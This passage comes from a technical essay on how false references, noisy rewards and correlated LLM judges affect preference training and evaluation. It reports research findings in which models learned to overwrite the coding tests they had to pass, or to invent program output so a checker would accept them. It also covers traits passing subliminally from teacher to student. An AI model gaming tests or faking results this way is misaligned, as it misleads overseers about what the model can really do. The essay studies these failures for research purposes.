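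Real models don't always behave as the formula predicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The formula predicts slower learning for both models.

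### One false word in a reference

Suppose the instruction is to explain briefly why summers in Europe are warmer than winters. A correct reference might say that the Earth's axis is tilted, so in summer the northern half leans towards the Sun, the Sun stands higher and the days are longer. It might add that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in July, so distance isn't the cause. Now suppose the writer explains the tilt correctly but believes a common mistake, and writes that the Earth is nearest to the Sun in July and that this makes the summer even warmer.

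The model writes five answers, and the judge compares every pair. The table assumes that the judge follows the reference and treats contradicting it as the worst fault:

| Answer | Content | Wins with the correct reference | Wins with the false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tilt, high Sun, long days | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | The same, and the Earth is farthest from the Sun in July | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | The same, and the Earth is nearest to the Sun in July | 0 | 4 |
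| 4 | Tilt only | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Like answer 1, but long-winded | 2 | 2 |

With the correct reference, the preference pair is answer 2 over answer 3, but the false reference reverses it. The false reference appears in all ten prompts and reverses the seven verdicts that involve answer 2 or 3. The other three verdicts compare answers that don't mention distance. Averaging more verdicts or swapping the order of the answers wouldn't help, because every prompt would still contain the false sentence.

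DPO then raises the probability of answer 3 relative to answer 2. If the two answers are identical up to "nearest" and "farthest", the probabilities of the shared words cancel out in the loss, so the update acts on the false word and whatever follows it. The answers in most pairs differ in many places, so a single mistake has less influence on the update.

The damage from a reference error depends on which answers the model writes. If answer 3 were missing, answer 1 would rank first and answer 2 would still rank last, so the model would learn to leave out a true remark. If no answer mentioned distance, the error would probably not affect the labels.

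The imitation stage makes the worst case more likely because the model has already copied the false sentence twice. The model may then write that sentence more often and, because it also acts as the judge, may be less likely to override the reference. If the judge that scores the finished model also treats the sentence as correct, the benchmark won't reveal the problem.

One bad reference among 60,000 probably matters little. Errors that many references share, such as an outdated fact that the writer always gets wrong, should do more damage, and Gupta and Joshi report a result that fits this. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of answer groups lowered scores by less than two points. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. So errors can affect every answer to a question without doing much damage, as long as they follow no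 pattern from one question to the next.

### Rewarding answers that repeat an error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared random and systematic errors in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program supplied the right answers, so the researchers could add any error they chose. With correct rewards, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but had little effect on final accuracy.

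Accepting certain wrong answers did far more damage. In one run, the checker accepted every answer that contained the word "python", and final accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The model had learned to write a short program and invent its output. When the checker instead accepted every answer containing "Certainly", the model put that word before mostly sound arithmetic, and final accuracy was 64.3%.

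The researchers explain the difference by how good the answers containing the word were to begin with. For a feature $t$, they define

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers with that feature, and $A^*(y)$ is how far an answer's correct reward lies above or below the average for its question, divided by the spread. If the feature is common and $C(t)$ is negative, rewarding it teaches the model to answer badly and training collapses. If $C(t)$ is positive, the model keeps much of its skill but stops improving, since it already gets full reward.

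The false claim about July is like "Certainly" if it mostly appears in answers that otherwise explain the seasons well. The model would keep the good explanation but add a false sentence. A reference that used a wrong method, such as an incorrect formula for a dose, could do more harm because everything after that step would also be wrong.

Errors in a single direction also did more damage than the error rate suggested. Egashira and colleagues first had the checker accept wrong answers within a certain distance of the true one on either side, then on only one side. This halved the range of accepted errors, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. Perhaps errors on both sides had partly cancelled out, while one-sided errors consistently pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. A few references with the same misconception may therefore do more harm than a larger number with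 unrelated mistakes.

These results probably overstate the risk for Shi and colleagues' pipeline. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, so it can make a new mistake that earns reward and then repeat it more often. The DPO run uses only answers written before it begins, so it can reinforce only mistakes already in them. Repeated rounds of writing, judging and training would bring back the risk of reinforcing new mistakes.

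Some evidence also comes from tasks without exact answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak judge marked medical answers against lists of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. They also cite an experiment in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left the trained model worse than it started, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. A judge with 81% accuracy should have improved the model if its errors were random, so many of the errors were probably systematic.

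### Why studies of wrong answer keys disagree

A wrong answer key is the closest thing in reinforcement learning to a false reference. The checker works correctly but compares every answer with a wrong solution. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does, partly because some of the keys they treated as wrong were correct.

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys made from the model's own wrong answers and found surprisingly large gains. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked that dataset and discarded 16.4% of it because the supposedly wrong keys were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had not matched equivalent answers written in different forms.

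A model trained with only truly wrong answer keys scored 9.0 points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than one trained with clean keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its result in a box. Averaged over five benchmarks, the drop grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. A model trained with random whole numbers as keys performed worse than it had before training.

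Accidental human mistakes were harmful too. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original set gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected set. None of the algorithms they tried on the maths data, including one designed for random errors, made up for the wrong answer keys.

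*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced answer keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the keys corrupted. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because a model can improve on its starting point and still do worse than it would have with clean keys. Tolerance varied between models. Llama began to do worse in maths and science at 50% corruption, and it learned the corrupted maths keys almost as fast as the correct ones.

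Even rewards that contain no information can raise a model's score. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. One reason may be that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also found gains on newly generated problems, which memorisation of the test can't fully explain. Another proposed cause is a bias in how the training algorithm limits large updates, though *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes disagreement over it.

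A higher benchmark score doesn't show that the labels were right, because training may only have made existing skills easier to use. The model could still have learned a mistake from the references, especially if the benchmark doesn't test for it.

### When wrong references do no harm

A wrong key can still give the right reward, just as a wrong reference can lead a judge to the right verdict. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses the model's most common answer to each question as the key. At the start of one run, 37% of the keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When a key was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it, so the checker still rejected them.

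This protection can disappear as training goes on. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on answer keys from its own majority vote improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The keys had been getting less accurate before the collapse, because the model's answers increasingly agreed on the same mistakes. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out the wrong keys.

Shi and colleagues avoid this loop by having another model write the references once, in advance. But their imitation stage could weaken this protection by making the student's mistakes more like that model's.

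### Penalising correct answers

Incomplete references can make a judge reject correct answers, and answer keys in maths have a similar problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xu and colleagues, which found that 38.5% of the 226,000 answers a checker had rejected were correct. Most of these correct answers differed from the key in language, format or notation. A model trained with the checker's mistakes scored 51.82, compared with 54.46 when many of them were corrected.

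The loss is small because the model can usually find another way to give the same answer. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to do arithmetic in Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words, which made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models learned more slowly but still got better at arithmetic.

When the reference lacks useful content, a model may not be able to avoid a penalty by rewording its answer. If a judge penalises the true remark that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in July, the model can avoid the penalty only by leaving the remark out. The rule in the RefEval prompt against content beyond the reference could therefore teach a model to give narrower answers, even when every sentence in the references is true.

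If this happens across many instructions, the model may learn to omit content in general. That could be an improvement if most of the extra content was padding, but it would be a loss if the references were incomplete. An evaluation judge that also prefers short answers would score the model higher in either case.

### Errors that the model copies during imitation

Errors pass into the model most directly through imitation. But the available experiments mostly trace style, habits or hidden preferences, and provide less evidence about how reliably a student model picks up a single false fact.

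In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which model had taught a student model from the student's answers. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues. The student's typical patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech worked better because they resembled the teacher's. A student can therefore pick up how its teacher builds sentences without repeating its wording.

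Students can also learn to cheat from the solutions they imitate. Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments by Khalifa and colleagues on coding tasks in which a model could overwrite the tests it was supposed to pass. Six models first imitated worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained this trick. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their real performance stopped improving. These shares are similar, so they are weak evidence that imitation made cheating more common. Imitation seems to have had a stronger effect on how much the cheating harmed real performance. Keeping only the solutions that really solved the task removed the inherited cheating.

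A model can pick up a trait from text that contains no visible trace of it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a favourite animal and had it write sequences of numbers. Student models trained on the filtered numbers came to prefer the same animal, an effect called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) adapts the design to models that haven't yet had chat training. It compares how likely a student and a matched control are to name the animal when asked for a favourite. It also tests questions about arithmetic or world knowledge, where an animal's name would make no sense, to check whether training has made the name more likely everywhere.

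Removing every false statement from a set of references might still leave other traits of their writer in place. These traits transfer more strongly when teacher and student have the same architecture, so the effect may be weak between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. It could matter more for a model that writes its own references or gets them from a closely related model.

### Can preference labels carry a trait on their own?

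A preference label carries only one bit of information, which answer won, but thousands of labels can form a pattern. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a neutral student and a judge instructed to love a certain animal. The student wrote five number sequences for each prompt, the judge chose the best and worst, and the student trained on those pairs with DPO. In a comparison run, the researchers swapped the best and worst sequences.

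They then asked both trained students for their favourite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions. The student trained on the normal labels favoured the judge's animal more than the other student did on 96% of questions for lions, 82% for cats and 52% for pandas, the last of which is no better than chance.

The researchers, however, ranked the sequences by how much more probable each became when the judge was instructed to love the animal, whereas an ordinary judge is asked which sequence is better. When they instead asked the same model to read two sequences and name the one it preferred, the figures were 12% for lions, 0% for cats and 34% for pandas, so the effect went in the wrong direction. A judge both trained and instructed to love the animal gave 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats.

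*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that an LLM judge's preference can pass to a student through the judge's scores in GRPO. The student wrote only numbers or invented syllables, yet its preference moved towards the judge's favourite animal, compared with a run whose judge favoured another. To a first approximation, the trait passes through the covariance between the judge's scores and how strongly each text is linked to that preference inside the student. No single text has to mention the animal. However, only a small part of the judges' effect on the student differed between judges. In this design, 96% to 99.6% of the effect was common to all of them.

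In reference-guided self-improvement, the judge is a copy of the student, so the student already has the judge's traits. A trait of the reference's writer would first have to influence the judge through the reference in the prompt, and then pass to the student through the judge's labels. These experiments tested only the second step. Ordinary errors can pass more easily, because a judge can read a false claim in the reference and reward answers that explicitly repeat it.

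### When the evaluation judge shares the blind spot

A developer will notice an error only if the evaluation can detect it. If the same model writes the training data and scores the result, it may reward its own habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this by having three models each write answers to the same 30,000 instructions from UltraFeedback. They trained two student models to imitate each set of answers separately. The same three models then judged the students against one another on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

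For each student, let $w_{\text{own}}$ be its win rate according to the model that wrote its training data, and $w_{\text{other}}$ its win rate according to the rival student's writer. The bias in its favour is

$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - \bar{w}}{\bar{w}}, \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

The leakage score averages this over the two students in a pair. A score of 24% would result if each student won 62% of the time with its own writer as the judge and 38% with the other. These are the average scores over both benchmarks:

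| Writers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Leakage was large in both pairs that included Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. The low score for GPT-4o and Llama doesn't show that they judged fairly, because the score measures only disagreement between two judges, and any bias they share cancels out. If both favor the same style or make the same factual error, such as placing the Earth nearest to the Sun in July, the score will still be close to zero.

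The smallest students had the highest leakage scores, perhaps because they learn a teacher's format more easily than its knowledge. The bias also grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model. Both findings matter for a small student trained on references from a single source.

Shi and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 for their main references and OpenAI models for the final scores. This avoids the most obvious link between references and scores, but both companies' models could still have learned the same misconception from the same public texts. A stronger judge may not help much either. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers with nearly equal scores and found that more capable models were often no less biased towards their own answers. That study relied on GPT-5 and Gemini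 2.5 Pro to decide which answers were equally good, so any error those two share would have affected its baseline too.

Adding more judges has the same limit. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges together were worth only about two independent votes.

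## When is it worth paying for better references?

Adding more judges does little to correct the errors they share, so a developer may prefer to spend money on better references. The price depends mostly on whether a machine or a person does the work.

### Forty dollars or sixty thousand hours

DeepSeek-V3 wrote the 60,000 references for Shi and colleagues for about US$40. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), which introduced BFF-Bench, reports that each finance question and answer took about one hour to create, clean and verify. At that rate, 60,000 references would take one person about 30 years of full-time work.

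The editor in the Oracle experiment corrected only 7.2% of the references, so the table also shows the cost for that share. The dollar figures for experts are based on an assumed wage of $50 an hour, because the analysts worked on BFF-Bench as part of their salaried jobs.

| Source | All 60,000 references | 7.2% of them (about 4,300) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $40 | $3 |
| Experts, one hour each | 60,000 hours, or $3 million | 4,300 hours, or about $216,000 |

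The hourly figure is only a rough guide to the cost of editing. It includes inventing a difficult question as well as answering it, and other analysts then reviewed each answer and any correction a reviewer proposed. Fixing a short explanation of why the sea is salty might take three minutes. But a general training set covers law, medicine, programming and much else, so it needs many kinds of expert.

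The 4,300 hours also don't include the work of finding the references to edit. Shi and colleagues found theirs by comparing GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels, which a training set usually lacks. A developer who had such labels for every pair could train on them directly and wouldn't need a judge. Without labels, someone has to read all the references. At five minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours, which is more than the editing takes.

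One expert's reading also doesn't settle every case. In the BFF-Bench study, three people graded each model answer with a verified reference. All three agreed on whether the answer was right or wrong for only 54% of the answers. For 14%, they reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure.

### Finding suspect references without human labels

One cheap method is to buy a second set of references from a different model and look for contradictions. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case where researchers tried a second model to save money and found that its output contradicted the first model's on one item. This led them to a wrong translation that had already passed their checks. We can't tell from one case how often this works, and two different answers may both be good.

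Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, ran a larger test. One model writes an answer, and a second model reads it without writing anything. The method measures how improbable the second model finds each token:

$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_v$ is the probability the second model assigns to token $y_t$ given the tokens before it. A high value of the formula means the second model would have been unlikely to write that answer.

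The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be stronger than the first, which suggests that differences in training matter more than differences in ability. On trivia questions, though, a stronger second model helped.

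These were answers from models with at most 8 billion parameters, not references from a frontier model. CMP is also less sensitive to a false word in a long reference than in a multiple-choice answer, because it averages over all the tokens. If a reference has 300 tokens and the second model gives a false word a probability of 0.001, where it would have given the correct word 0.5, the false word raises CMP by only about 2%. On GSM8K, where models write out solutions to school maths problems, the four model pairs in the paper's main table scored between 0.65 and 0.70. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers worked better than CMP. This took 10 to 100 times as much computation per question, but it is still cheap compared with paying an expert.

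Even a mediocre detector can save a lot of reading. Suppose that 5% of the 60,000 references have a serious flaw, and that a detector flags half of the flawed ones and a fifth of the sound ones, which is roughly consistent with an AUROC of 0.73. An expert would then read about 12,900 references instead of 60,000, which at five minutes each would take about 1,075 hours instead of 5,000. The expert would find 1,500 of the 3,000 flawed references, and the other 1,500 would stay in the set.

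A developer could also look for wrong references by checking where the judge disagrees with them, for example by running each comparison with and without the reference and flagging any change in the verdict. But a change often means that the reference corrected the judge, as it mostly did in Kranti and Vajjala's tests, so the method would flag many good references on hard questions. It would also miss a wrong reference when the judge makes the same error, and a judge that follows references as closely as GPT-5 does rarely gives any sign that one is wrong.

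Gorbett and Jana found that asking a model directly whether a reference is correct was far less informative than CMP on the maths problems. Their small models may be bad at answering this question, so the result may not hold for the best models of 2026.

Checking references against sources is slower but can find errors that every model makes. A person or a program splits the reference into claims and looks each one up. A claim that the Earth is nearest to the Sun in July would fail this check even if every model made it. Sources are less useful for deciding whether an answer is complete or has the right tone, and checking some claims requires a calculation over many documents.

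Speech recognition has a version of this check, because the recording is the source. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) uses a panel of accurate, independent models to find errors in reference transcripts. The method compares each model's transcript with the reference word by word and records the corrections that the audio supports. The researchers chose VoxPopuli, a dataset known for its many reference errors, partly because human annotations were available to validate the results. The method would be harder to apply to most open-ended instructions, because they have no equivalent of the recording.

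### Voting over several references

Instead of finding the bad references, a developer can try to outvote them. Shi and colleagues had the judge compare the same two answers several times, each time with a reference from a different model, and took the majority verdict. The last column gives the number of judgments that each option would need in their training run:

| References per instruction | Average accuracy of the 11 judges | Judgments for 60,000 instructions |
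|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.4% | 600,000 |
| 2 (simulated) | 81.8% | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 82.2% | 1.8 million |
| 5 | 82.3% | 3 million |

Three references added 0.8 points, and two more added only 0.1. The single-reference score is higher than the 79.1% reported elsewhere in the paper for RefEval with GPT-4o's references. The paper doesn't explain the score's label, "Single Best (Avg)", which may mean that it comes from the best of several writers. The differences between the rows are probably more reliable than the scores.

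In a separate table, which leaves out HREF, voting raised accuracy by 1.7 points on LLMBar-Natural and 1.1 on InstruSum but hardly changed it on MT-Bench or LLMBar-Adversarial. Putting three references into a single prompt gave lower accuracy than RefEval with one reference, which reached 78.2%. Accuracy was 76.2% when the judge considered overall similarity to all three and 74.8% when it looked for the closest match.

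The extra references cost little, but tripling the number of judgments triples the computing. Repeating the judgments also shows which verdicts change with the reference, and a person could check those comparisons or the developer could drop them.

### Voting can't remove errors that all the sources share

Suppose that on 5% of instructions every available model makes the same mistake, and that on the rest each model is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A single reference is wrong 14.5% of the time. The majority of three references is wrong 7.7% of the time, and the majority of five 5.8%. Adding more references can't bring the error rate below 5%.

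*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a more general formula. If each of $N$ votes is right with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two votes, the variance of the share of correct votes is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(1+(N-1)\rho\right)$$

Independent votes would have a variance of $p(1-p)/N$. The $N$ correlated votes are therefore worth about

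$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. When one judge votes several times with different references, the correlation is probably higher, because the judge brings the same weaknesses to every vote.

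Models often share specific wrong answers, too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't identify which one.

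Paying for stronger models doesn't solve this problem, and it may make the remaining errors more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Hossain and colleagues likewise found stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies. Two strong models may therefore agree on a wrong reference, so comparing references can miss an error for the same reason that voting can.

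More elaborate ways of combining judges' opinions have helped little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested established methods that give better judges more weight. Even when given the correct labels, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by 0.06 points. Letting judges debate didn't help either, because a confident judge could talk another out of a correct verdict.

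### How many human labels can a judge save?

Detecting some errors therefore requires human labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows how many of those labels a judge can replace when the aim is to measure a model's quality.

In the usual method, a judge marks many answers, and people mark a few of the same kind to correct the judge's bias. For example, suppose a judge approves 85% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, the judge approves 82% and people approve 75%. The judge's approval rate is 7 points too high on those 200, so the corrected estimate for the model is 78%.

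With an unlimited supply of judge verdicts, this works as well as multiplying the number of human labels by at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better when both kinds of mark are simply right or wrong. They also proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge's marks are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers, provided that the judge is right at least half the time. Then $\tau$ is at most 2, and a developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500.

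A judge that often agrees with people is still subject to the limit. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with people 90% of the time but saves no labels. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible saving with right-or-wrong marks was less than a factor of two, and often much less, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the method can save up to a factor of four. A correct reference can make judging easier, but someone has to verify it first. In a benchmark, each reference needs to be verified only once because it works for every later model, while a human label applies only to the answer it was given for.

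The theorem is about evaluation. To estimate a model's score, a developer has to know how biased the judge is, and measuring that bias takes human labels. Training has no such step, so the theorem doesn't imply that half the preference pairs in a training set need human labels. It does matter to a developer who wants to evaluate whether an expensive set of references produced a better model.

### What to pay for

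A better judging prompt is usually the first thing to try. With the same GPT-4o references, the choice of prompt changed accuracy by about five points, compared with 0.8 points for voting over three references. About 500 human-labelled comparisons from the developer's own task should usually be enough to detect a five-point difference. The developer should include a prompt without a reference in the same test.

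Leaving out the reference makes sense when the judge alone is right more often than the break-even formula requires. A strong 2026 judge may well do so on ordinary instructions. Leaving out the reference also makes sense for requests with many good answers, if the test shows that references make the judge too narrow. The choice can differ between types of instruction within one training set.

A stronger reference model is worth buying when the student will also imitate the references, since Shi and colleagues saw the largest differences in that case. Even a model that cost 50 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 would write 60,000 references for $2,000, the price of 40 expert hours at $50 each. But a stronger model doesn't always write better references, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro were too long, so it's sensible to train on a small sample first. The reference model should also come from a different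 family than the judge, because Krumdick and colleagues warn that checking a judge's own references for correctness may not stop it from favouring its own work.

Human editing is most useful when neither the judge nor the available reference models can answer correctly, and when a mistake would be serious, as in medicine or finance. Krumdick and colleagues recommend that people at least verify the references, and their results suggest that a verified machine answer is nearly as good as a human one. The cost is manageable for a benchmark or a small training set. *BLEUBERI* got its best result from 1,000 instructions, and an expert spending ten minutes on each reference could check that many in about 170 hours. In a large set, experts can save time by looking for mistakes that the reference model repeats. If it always gives an outdated tax rate, for example, they can search for that rate and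 correct every reference that contains it.
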